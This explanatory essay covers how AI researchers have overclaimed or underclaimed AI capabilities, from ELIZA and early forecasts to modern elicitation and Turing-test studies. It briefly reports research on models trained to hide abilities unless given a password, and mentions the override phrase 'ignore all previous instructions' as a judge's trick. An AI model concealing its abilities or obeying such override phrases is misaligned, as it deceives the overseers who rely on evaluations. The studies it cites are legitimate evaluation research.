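# How AI Researchers Have Recognized or Missed Jumps in What AI Systems Can Do

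## What a capability jump is and how a field can misjudge one

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to get machines to do what people do by thinking, such as playing chess, translating a letter, or proving a theorem. Its founders met at Dartmouth College in 1956, and researchers have had to judge their machines' progress ever since. Some have credited programs with abilities they lacked, while others have overlooked abilities that systems already had or expected an ability to arrive decades later than it did.

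A *capability jump* is a change after which a system can do a kind of task that it could not usefully do before. A translation program that goes from two mistakes per page to one has made an ordinary improvement, but it has made a jump once a company can send out its letters without a human translator reading them. Because the definition depends on usefulness, a jump may follow years of slow gains, without a sudden rise in any score. Sometimes scores also rise sharply. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) cites tests by the security firm Irregular in which success on the hardest tier of tasks went from near zero to roughly 60%.

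### Language models and how people test them

Most of the recent arguments concern language models, which are programs that predict the next piece of text. This lets them write, answer questions and, with suitable software, operate a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey for policymakers, describes how developers build one. They run billions or trillions of examples through a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the output is wrong. Then they train the network further on narrower material or reward it for good answers. Because developers don't program the abilities by hand, nobody has a full list of them when training ends.

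A *prompt* is the text a person gives to a model. One prompt in the report is a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. One model answered "a sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. Another model, of a type that developers train to write out intermediate steps first (a *chain of thought*), considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose coffee beans. Developers measure such text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model's budget is the number of tokens it may use on a task.

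Researchers compare AI systems using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark might consist of a hundred faulty programs and software that checks each repair. A score describes how one system did on those tasks when the test was run in a particular way. Inferring what the system can do from that score requires an argument, which can be wrong.

### Capability and performance

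Cognitive scientists have distinguished competence from performance since Noam Chomsky did so in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the distinction to language models in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. Performance is how closely a system's behavior meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can pass an exam by cheating, without the competence it is meant to test, or fail it by panicking despite being well prepared.

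*Capability*, a more practical notion related to competence, is what a system can do under the best conditions anyone could reasonably give it. An example from Millière and Rathkopf shows how much a test result can differ from capability. Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a model tracks English grammar. She can show it "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask which sentence is better, or she can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. When Hu and Frank tried both methods, comparing probabilities often gave better results. The question had added a second task, explicitly judging grammar, and some models failed at that.

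*Elicitation* means getting a system to show an ability it has, through better prompts, tools, extra computing time or light further training. It can overturn a conclusion that the system lacks the ability. AISI's simulated cyberattack The Last Ones would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI reports that no model it tested could complete the attack on a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates the longest hacking task, measured in human working time, that a model completes four times out of five. For the best models, the estimate was about 2 hours on a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours on 50 million.

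Hacking might be a special case, so McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They raised the compute budgets to between ten and a thousand times the usual size and let a model submit up to 999 answers per task. In half of the runs, the software told the model whether each answer was right, which few real users can do. In the other half, it only acknowledged the answer. Scores on hard mathematics and command-line programming kept rising well past the usual budgets, though the mathematics set held only 12 problems. On medical conversations, every model levelled off within its usual budget. A single low score is therefore not enough to determine whether the model lacks the ability or the test stopped too soon.

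A claim that a model has a capability needs a demonstrated success, achieved with help that did not contain the solution. Otherwise, people could blame any failure on bad elicitation, and no failure would count against what they believed about a model. Researchers can also check their elicitation methods on models whose abilities they already know. For *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to reveal certain abilities only when given a password, then tried to bring out those abilities without it. Light further training worked best and examples in the prompt worked fairly well, but directly altering a model's internal signals was ineffective. A search that finds no capability is therefore weak evidence of its absence if it used only weak methods.

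High scores can also mislead. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that two systems that both score 99% on a test may differ a good deal, because the test has no questions left that are hard enough to separate them. It proposes inferring a capability from varied results on tasks of known difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap" in which benchmark results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because real work contains complications that the tests leave out.

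### Four ways to be wrong

A field can misjudge AI capabilities in four ways. Researchers can *overclaim*, crediting a current system with more ability than it has, or *underclaim*, crediting it with less. Forecasters can expect an ability too early or too late.

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) cites, as an example of overclaiming, a prominent 2018 paper that announced "human parity" in machine translation, though the system fell well short of what most people would expect of a human-level translator.

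Millière and Rathkopf recount a case of underclaiming. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues reported that people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs across nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences than the people had faced.

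The standard example of a forecast that was too early comes from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

The newest example of a forecast that was too late comes from mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), published in November 2025, reports the expectations of 339 experts. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open questions. For 2027 the median was 10%. On November 20, 2026, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Levent Alpöge announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the list. Independent mathematicians confirmed the computer-checkable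 proof the next day. This outcome counts against the forecasters, although one outcome cannot refute a 10% forecast. It counts more heavily if their other misses were also underestimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions) had earlier underestimated progress on three benchmarks.

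People make the two errors about the present for different reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) pairs anthropomorphism, reading human traits into a machine too readily, with anthropodenial, the primatologist Frans de Waal's term for dismissing a capacity because it does not look like ours. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that researchers guard so hard against anthropomorphism that they fall into anthropodenial. They observe that researchers routinely ask whether a model's success is real but seldom ask the same about its failure.

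Misjudging what models can do now also distorts forecasts. AISI fitted a trend to the hacking abilities of models released over the past year, and the trend was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A forecaster who relied on the results from the lower limit would have underestimated both the models' current abilities and how fast they were improving.

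### Three dates for every ability

An ability's *arrival* is the date a system first had it, its *demonstration* is the date someone first showed it, and its *acceptance* is the date the field generally agreed that it existed. *Recognition lag* is the time from arrival to acceptance.

In an invented case, a company releases a language model in March 2031. Lawyers ask it whether any clauses in long contracts contradict each other, and its answers are no better than chance. In November a graduate student tells the same model to list every obligation in the contract and then compare them two at a time, and it finds nine in ten of the contradictions. She posts her results, but hardly anyone reads them. The following summer a journal publishes a study in which a cheaper, older model fails at the task. The study's title is about what "AI" cannot do, and other authors cite it. Two more groups repeat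 the student's experiment in 2033, and by that September new surveys of the subject treat the ability as settled. The ability arrived in March 2031, was demonstrated in November 2031 and was accepted in September 2033, so the recognition lag is thirty months. Poor elicitation accounts for eight of those months and slow persuasion for the other twenty-two.

Nobody could have known the date of arrival in March 2031. People work it out later by trying the successful method on older systems, and the date moves earlier if one of those systems can also do the task. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have drawn hidden capabilities out of models long after release. The date of acceptance is also imprecise, because specialists may agree years before researchers in neighboring fields do. When a field overclaims, acceptance comes before arrival, so the lag between the two dates is negative.

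The journal article in the example is invented, but articles like it are common. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular models tested. The median paper tested models well behind the best available at the time. The gap was about 1.3 times the distance between two models from one company that were a major version and a product tier apart. This figure may be too high, because most papers omit their test dates and the auditors had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and a rated model, the gap was about a third as big. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests with better models, so their figures show how often a reader could be misled, but not how many findings would change.

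### Why it is hard to keep score

One difficulty in judging past statements about AI is that many are too vague to mark right or wrong. Tetlock and Karger remark that public debates about AI are full of bold claims but rarely end in forecasts precise enough to be proven wrong. Simon's chess prediction was precise enough, but in the same talk he also said that the problems machines could handle would match the range of the human mind "in a visible future", and gave no date by which to judge it. In 1977 John McCarthy, another founder of the field, gave a range of five to 500 years.

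Famous quotations also lose their context. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, looked up Simon's often-quoted 1960 line that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Simon was discussing economics, and he went on to say that people would keep their advantage in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. His forecast about technology was still bold, but less sweeping than the line alone suggests. Marvin Minsky flatly denied making an even more extravagant prediction that *Life* magazine attributed to him in 1970.

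The surviving forecasts also may not represent what most researchers expected. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI and found that about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, one close-knit circle of futurists and a single series of interviews. The vast majority of early papers in the field contain nothing about the pace of progress. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it, and failed bold predictions make better anecdotes than accurate cautious ones.

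Researchers in the field never shared one opinion, so a historian can find someone to quote as evidence of either a foolish consensus or a wise one. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. In 1961, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, told a panel about a friend's chart that ranked computer scientists by how close to thinking they believed machines to be. It ran from people who saw computers as glorified slide rules to people who thought they were nearly thinking already, and the friend had put Shannon slightly to one side of the center.

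### Judging by what people could have known

Even with a complete record, hindsight would still be a problem. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was easier to foresee than it really was (Roese and Vohs (2012), *Hindsight Bias*). In the classic experiment, published by Baruch Fischhoff in 1975 and reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, students read a short account of a little-known episode, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some also read how it had ended, and for most of these the ending was false. All of them then estimated how likely each of four endings had been, given the facts in the account. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read an ending rated it as more likely than students who had not. The difference averaged 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. Telling students to answer as if they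 had not known the ending did not remove the bias, because they were largely unaware of the ending's effect on them.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts students thought important. Those who had read of a British victory thought it important that British officers had learned caution from early defeats, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory thought it hardly mattered. Anyone who searches the past for missed warning signs runs the same risk of judging facts by the outcome. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Muehlhauser admires a 1965 critique of AI by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, but concedes that he will never know how it would have read to someone who didn't know what happened in the next fifty years.

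Roese and Vohs give the example of a doctor on trial for missing a tumor in an X-ray that looks normal to the unaided eye. A colleague who has seen a later X-ray, in which the tumor is unmistakable, testifies that the doctor should have seen it. The law in many countries forbids that reasoning and lets a court judge a defendant only by what he or she could reasonably have known at the time. It is fair to judge AI researchers by the same rule, which excuses them for lacking evidence that did not yet exist but not for skipping an easy test that anyone could have run.

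Under that rule, the same practice can be sensible in one year and a mistake in another. AISI says that until recently, a bigger token budget seldom changed a model's results. Many models lost track of what they were doing or could not recover from a wrong turn, so extra tokens mostly added expense. Capping the budget then saved money with little loss of accuracy. Now that AISI has published its results, an evaluator who keeps the same cap and reports the score as the most a model can do is underclaiming.

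## Inferring understanding from conversation: ELIZA and later chatbots

The easiest way to judge a machine that uses language is to talk to it. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a formal version of this, now called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell which is which. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that could keep a conversation going without understanding any of it. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explained the program's workings in detail because Weizenbaum wanted readers to stop being impressed by it, and he thought few programs had ever needed such a reappraisal more.

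### How ELIZA produced a reply

ELIZA followed a script, a list of keywords with instructions for each. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers. Such therapists often repeat a patient's words as a question. The largest list Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords.

His sample conversation includes the sentence "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." ELIZA read it from left to right and found no keyword before the comma, so it threw away "Well". Then it found "my", a keyword with a rank of 2. It swapped pronouns as it went, turning "my" into "your" and "me" into "you", which left "your boyfriend made you come here".

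ELIZA next tried the patterns listed under "my". The first required "your" and, somewhere after it, a word the script labelled as a family member, such as "mother". "Boyfriend" had no such label, so the match failed. The second pattern required only "your", with any words before and after. ELIZA used it to split the sentence into an empty piece, the word "your", and "boyfriend made you come here". The pattern's first reply template was "your" followed by the third piece, so ELIZA typed YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE. The next sentence to match this pattern would get the second template, which begins "Why do you say".

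When a sentence contains several keywords, ELIZA responds to the one with the highest rank. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" outranks "I", so ELIZA asks who in particular the speaker is thinking of. Weizenbaum reasoned that people who say "everybody" usually have someone specific in mind. He gave "computer" a rank of 50, so ELIZA was likely to ask a patient who mentioned computers whether computers worried them.

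If a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA could use a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or a reply it had saved earlier. Whenever "my" was the top keyword, the program prepared a second reply and put it in a queue. Near the end of the sample conversation, the patient types the single word "Bullies", which is not a keyword, and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The program had only taken the oldest reply from its queue, but the question reads like the insight of a therapist who has been connecting the patient's remarks. Weizenbaum (1967) pointed out in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that every other reply in the conversation depends only on the line just before it.

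*ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) reports the discovery of an original printout of ELIZA in Weizenbaum's archives and its revival on an emulated 1960s computer. The program reproduces the published conversation almost exactly, so readers don't have to take that sample on trust.

### Who believed in it

Weizenbaum did not overstate what ELIZA, his 1966 program, could do. In an earlier, sour article about a program that played the board game gomoku, he had proposed measuring an AI programmer's success by the percentage of observers fooled, multiplied by how long they stayed fooled. Shrager (2024) reprints part of that article in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* and argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret machines, and that its fame as a chatbot was an accident.

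ELIZA seemed to understand people largely because it played a therapist. If a patient mentions a boat ride and a psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. People who made the same assumption about ELIZA supplied the knowledge that the program lacked. Weizenbaum also told people to play the part of a patient before they began, and he admitted that the replies quickly got worse when they stopped.

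It is hard to say how many people were fooled. Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he did not say how many or what he had told them. The famous story about his secretary first appeared in the 1967 paper. She asked to try the program and, after typing a few sentences, asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum added that she knew she was talking to a machine. Her request shows that she wanted privacy, but it does not show that she thought the program understood her. He retold the story in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, and concluded more harshly that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

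Both anecdotes rest on his word alone, but there is some testimony from others. Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* quotes an unnamed MIT professor who was amazed at the extent to which people did not understand that they were talking to a computer. In 1968 Daniel Bobrow, a researcher at the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, reported that one of its vice-presidents had typed to a version of ELIZA, thinking he was typing to Bobrow, and had become annoyed at the replies. These accounts make it likely that ELIZA fooled some people for a while, but they don't show how often.

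The more consequential claims came from psychiatry. In February 1966, a month after the ELIZA paper, Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) described a related program in *A computer method of psychotherapy*. They wrote, in a passage quoted by the mental health network eMHIC, that a computer system could handle "several hundred patients an hour", with the human therapist still involved in its design and operation. Kenneth Colby, the psychiatrist among them, had worked at a large state hospital where, according to 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect*, patients were lucky to see a therapist once a month. The shortage he wanted to solve was real, and a program can be useful without understanding anyone. But a smooth conversation was no evidence that patients would get better. Weizenbaum thought that the unsolved technical problems alone would delay a computer therapist for "a very long time".

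Weizenbaum was less careful about his own next program. In a 1967 paper, he described a new ELIZA that could calculate the area of a ball after checking with the user that a ball was a sphere. He wrote at the end of the paper that his later programs "understood what they were being told". He meant this loosely, arguing that understanding is always relative to a purpose and that no human understands another completely. But a reader who skipped that argument would have come away with the impression that the program understood its users, which he had tried to dispel a year earlier.

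### What a fluent reply is worth

People now use the term *ELIZA effect* for reading more understanding into a program's words than is there. This is a mistake of inference, because fluent replies are evidence of understanding only if a system without understanding would rarely produce them.

Suppose a program that understands its user gives a fitting reply 95% of the time, and a program that doesn't gives one 80% of the time. A fitting reply then multiplies the odds that the program understands by 95/80, or about 1.2. Twenty such replies would multiply the odds by about 31 if each were independent evidence, but they aren't, because a trick that works once will usually work again. Now suppose the first program answers a particular question correctly 90% of the time and the second only 1% of the time. One correct answer to that question multiplies the odds by 90.

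Weizenbaum wrote that the crucial test of understanding was whether the subject could "draw valid conclusions from what he is being told". Someone might type, "My sister is taller than my mother. Tell me which one is shorter." Under the DOCTOR script, ELIZA drops everything after the first period because it has already found a keyword. It then matches "your", which it has substituted for "my", with a family member and types TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY. A therapist might well say that, but it doesn't answer the question.

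### PARRY and LaMDA

Colby later built PARRY, a program that imitated a man with paranoid delusions about bookmakers and the Mafia. It tracked levels of fear, anger and mistrust, which rose or fell with what the interviewer typed. In 1972 he and his colleagues reported a test in which they mailed transcripts of interviews, some with PARRY and some with real patients, to 100 psychiatrists. Of the 41 who replied, 21 identified the program correctly, about what guessing would give. Computer scientists did no better, with 32 right out of 67.

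Colby took this as support for his model of paranoia, a narrower claim than that PARRY understood English. The support was weak even for that claim, because paranoid patients often evade questions or change the subject, so when PARRY failed to follow a question, the failure looked like a symptom. The psychiatrists who got the transcripts by mail also could not ask their own questions. In a 1974 letter, Weizenbaum mocked the method by announcing a model of a completely unresponsive patient, which matched the patient's behavior by not responding to any question.

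Fifty years later, chatbots conversed far better, but people still inferred understanding from conversation in much the same way. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that its language model LaMDA was sentient, and released an edited transcript as evidence. In the transcript, he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA's answer was yes. Although LaMDA had no family, another of its answers was that spending time with friends and family made it happy.

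LaMDA's answers varied with the questioner. When Nitasha Tiku, a reporter for the *Washington Post*, asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine replied that she had got a robot's answers because she had treated it like a robot. If he was right, his explanation also undermined his own transcript. That month, the writer Janelle Shane asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, what it was like to be a squirrel, and it described a squirrel's life just as confidently. If a model will describe being anything, its claim to be sentient is almost no evidence that it is.

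Google rejected the claim and fired Lemoine in July. Few researchers sided with him, so this was one engineer's overclaim rather than the field's. Because the claim was about whether LaMDA had experiences rather than what it could do, a person could reject it and still notice that LaMDA could talk sensibly about almost any subject, which ELIZA and PARRY could not.

### Turing tests with ELIZA as a baseline

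None of these episodes had a control group, but Jones and Bergen (2025) included one in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* by testing ELIZA alongside modern models. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose the one they believed was human. The participants were 126 students in San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research, and they took turns as interrogator and human witness. They completed 1,023 usable games.

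The researchers tested two of the models in two ways, with only an instruction to seem human and with a detailed persona. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine rather than the person as the human.

| System | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
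| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If interrogators had guessed at random, every system would have scored about 50%. ELIZA scored only 23%, so they were doing better than chance, and inattention can't explain the result for GPT-4.5. The same researchers' *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) criticized an earlier public experiment for having no such baseline. In the 2023 paper's own test, where interrogators met one witness at a time, ELIZA scored 22% and the best version of GPT-3.5 scored 20%.

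GPT-4.5 passed, but it is less clear what the test measures. GPT-4o could write working programs and translate between dozens of languages, yet it did no better than ELIZA, a keyword-matching program from 1966. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it was told to play a 19-year-old who used slang, left out periods and did not know much about the world, so a good deal of the task was hiding ability.

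Jones and Bergen answer that superficial tricks can't be the whole explanation, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person did. This is a fair argument against the idea that judges will accept anything, but style could still have been the deciding factor. Judges who go by slang and typing habits may prefer a machine with carefully chosen slang to a person who hasn't thought about how they type. Linguistic style was the most common kind of reason judges gave, and they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They were most accurate when they said something strange or tried a known trick for disrupting language models, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Knowing more about language models did not consistently help.

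### Feeling faster and being faster

Users can also be wrong about whether a system helps them, even when they use it every day for work they know well. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers brought 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. When allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor, with models from Anthropic.

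Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. Screen recordings showed that the programmers spent less time writing code and searching for information, but more time writing prompts, waiting, and checking the AI's output. Perhaps the work felt quicker because it took less effort.

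The trial measured how useful AI was to experts on large, familiar projects, so it is weak evidence about whether the models could write good code elsewhere. Its result also became outdated. METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, though the interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. For new recruits the estimate was 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. That is a good reason to distrust the estimates, and also a sign of how much the programmers had come to value the tools. The experiment could not establish whether they were now judging the benefit correctly.

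### Dismissing every chatbot as another ELIZA

ELIZA became a standard warning against inferring understanding from conversation, and people have applied that warning to systems it doesn't fit. In an April 2024 footnote, Shrager wrote that language models briefly appear to understand, but are "essentially as lost as ELIZA" once someone changes direction or refers to something said earlier.

Anyone could have checked this by telling each program their sister's name, talking about something else for twenty messages, and then asking for the name. ELIZA keeps only the few sentences in its queue, so it cannot answer. The leading models of early 2024 could take in prompts of 100,000 tokens or more and would normally have answered correctly. They sometimes lost track of long conversations and made things up, but they had information that ELIZA would have discarded, so Shrager was understating what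 they could do.

He reasoned that language models, like ELIZA, have no explicit representation of meaning and simply produce words according to patterns. This kind of argument works for ELIZA because its script fits on a couple of pages, and a reader can work out from it that the program will fail the question about the sister's height. Nobody can do the same with a network of billions of adjustable connections, and knowing that it predicts the next word isn't enough to work out which questions it will get wrong.

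In 1966, Weizenbaum described the temptation to dismiss a program once its workings have been explained. The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. ELIZA belonged with the curios because Weizenbaum's explanation of it was complete, but saying that a language model "only predicts the next word" leaves almost everything about its abilities unexplained.

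## Generalizing from small demonstrations: early AI forecasts

Unlike ELIZA, which only seemed to understand its users, other early programs could translate sentences or prove theorems, but only when the problems were small or the programmers had chosen them in advance. Researchers had to guess how the same methods would do on problems of ordinary size. Many assumed that a program that could solve a small version of a problem needed only more speed and memory to solve the full one.

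At a panel in 1961, Marvin Minsky thought it possible, but doubtful, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, "could be as intelligent as man in fairly broad areas" if it had a larger memory. Muehlhauser, who reprints the exchange, notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6, a 2015 phone, is 2.9 million times as fast at arithmetic as the IBM 704.

### How a search grows

Suppose a program solves puzzles by trying sequences of moves. If it has *b* choices at each step and the solution takes *d* steps, there are *b*^*d* sequences to try. With five choices per step, a nine-step puzzle has 5^9, or about 2 million, sequences. A computer that checks 1,000 sequences a second can check them all in about 33 minutes, which is fast enough for a demonstration.

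An eighteen-step puzzle has 3.8 trillion sequences, so the same computer would need 121 years, even though the puzzle looks only twice as hard. A computer 2.9 million times as fast would finish in 22 minutes, but it would need 81 years for a 27-step puzzle, which is only nine steps longer.

Cutting the number of choices helps far more. If a rule of thumb could safely rule out three of the five moves at each step, the eighteen-step puzzle would have only 2^18, or 262,144, sequences, and the slow computer would finish in under five minutes. AI researchers called such rules *heuristics*. McCarthy wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the field had known about this explosive growth from the beginning and had developed heuristics to reduce it. The optimists were therefore betting that heuristics that worked on small problems would keep working on large ones, or that people would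 easily find new ones.

### A translator with 250 words

On January 7, 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. It used six rules and a dictionary of 250 stems and endings. IBM's press release mentioned more than sixty sentences. Hutchins assembled a list of 65 in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, most of them about chemistry, such as "They prepare TNT out of coal."

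The program worked by matching code numbers in the dictionary. The Russian for "major general" puts the two words in the opposite order, so the entry for "general" carried the code 21 and the entry for "major" carried 110. When the program reached a 110, it looked back for a 21, and if it found one, it printed the two words in reverse order. The program used another rule to choose between two meanings of a word based on the word next to it. No Russian word could have more than two English translations. None of the sentences was a question, contained a "not" or had a subordinate clause.

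Léon Dostert, who led the project at Georgetown, forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" computers might well be translating several languages in important fields. He told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which was 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary but only about 17 times its number of rules. The demonstration did not support this ratio, because his team had fitted the dictionary and rules to sentences it already knew.

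Dostert was more careful about what the program could do. He called it a "Kitty Hawk" of electronic translation, after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights, and said that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. The program did run, and with a bigger dictionary it could have translated more chemistry sentences with the same few patterns. But the team had written entries specially for the general sentences in the demonstration, such as "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". The demonstration attracted money from the CIA, initially about $400,000 over three years. The enlarged Georgetown group studied the program's coding for a few months, then abandoned it and started again.

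In 1954, a visitor could have exposed the problem by asking for a translation of a sentence from that morning's *Pravda*. At a 1961 conference in Teddington, England, a different group showed excellent machine translations from *Pravda* but refused every request to try another Russian text. Hutchins concludes that the 1961 demonstration, unlike the one in 1954, was a deception.

### Theorems and puzzles

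In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw had more impressive results with the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous treatise on logic. The program often worked backward from a theorem, looking for a statement it already had that implied the theorem. According to *Allen Newell*, in *This Could Be Important*, the program and its successor seemed to confirm the ancient belief that reasoning was the glory of human intelligence. If so, researchers had already begun the hardest part of building an intelligent machine.

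The successor was the General Problem Solver, or GPS. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. GPS compared the current position with the goal and found that the largest disk was on the wrong peg. It looked for a move that would remove this difference, found that smaller disks were in the way, and made clearing them its next goal. It broke that goal down the same way until it reached a move it could make immediately.

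This method, called means-ends analysis, is general in that people use it for everything from puzzles to travel plans. But a person had to specify for GPS which differences mattered in each problem and which moves reduced them. That list is short for the Tower of Hanoi, but nobody knew how to write one for diagnosing a patient or running a company.

McCarthy traced the field's failed forecasts partly to the General Problem Solver (GPS). Its inventors believed that any problem could be put into a form GPS could handle, and they published predictions with specific dates on that basis. McCarthy thought the predictions might have come true if the inventors had been right about GPS. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997), Newell himself increasingly focused on the limitations that kept programs like GPS from becoming a general theory of the mind.

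### Simon's four predictions

Simon announced the four predictions, each with a ten-year deadline, on November 14, 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), describes the talk as their joint work.

| Prediction | Situation in November 1967 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A computer would "be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it | Programs played like amateurs | False |
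| A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | Programs mostly proved theorems that people already knew | False |
| A computer would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | Computers had composed music, but critics had not generally embraced it | Vague, probably false |
| Most theories in psychology would be computer programs or statements about them | Some were | False, but right about the direction |

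The first two forecasts were wrong by about the same factor. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and in 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Even then, EQP supplied only the proof, because people had posed the question.

The music prediction is hard to grade because Simon did not say how many critics had to accept the music. The year before he spoke, an audience in Illinois had heard part of the *Illiac Suite*, a string quartet composed with a computer. His psychology prediction did better, since the field really did change, though far short of the "most theories" he predicted. McCarthy reported in the early 1970s that psychologists had begun to explain behavior by complex data structures inside the mind, which the older behaviorism did not allow.

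At least one chess expert recalled seeing a problem with the chess prediction immediately. In a recollection included in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, he says he had read about the program behind the forecast and laughed, because he "knew too much about chess". He misdated the talk to 1956, so his memory of his reaction may also be imperfect.

### What the legend exaggerates

Simon did make his four predictions, but other famous examples of early hype are less reliable. His 1960 line about "any work that a man can do" is less sweeping in context. A 1970 *Life* article by Brad Darrach quotes Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, but Minsky denied the quotation.

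There are good reasons to believe Minsky's denial. Darrach described Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, hurrying from office to office, but according to a historian whom Muehlhauser quotes, it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked at the institute, said that the laboratory had been changing computers during Darrach's visit and had never demonstrated anything for him. Darrach also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him Ronald.

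Minsky's forecasts look less extreme without the *Life* quotation, but they still weren't cautious. In a book published in 1967, he predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

The 1972 survey gives a better idea of the range of opinion. Only about a quarter of the computer scientists expected human-level machines within 20 years. But the survey followed a decade of disappointments, so it doesn't show what the same people would have answered in 1960, and Muehlhauser found no earlier survey. He did find open disagreement at the 1961 panel. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers, asked "how long do we have to wait?" in response to Minsky's bets about what the 704 could do.

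### Testing translation on ordinary text

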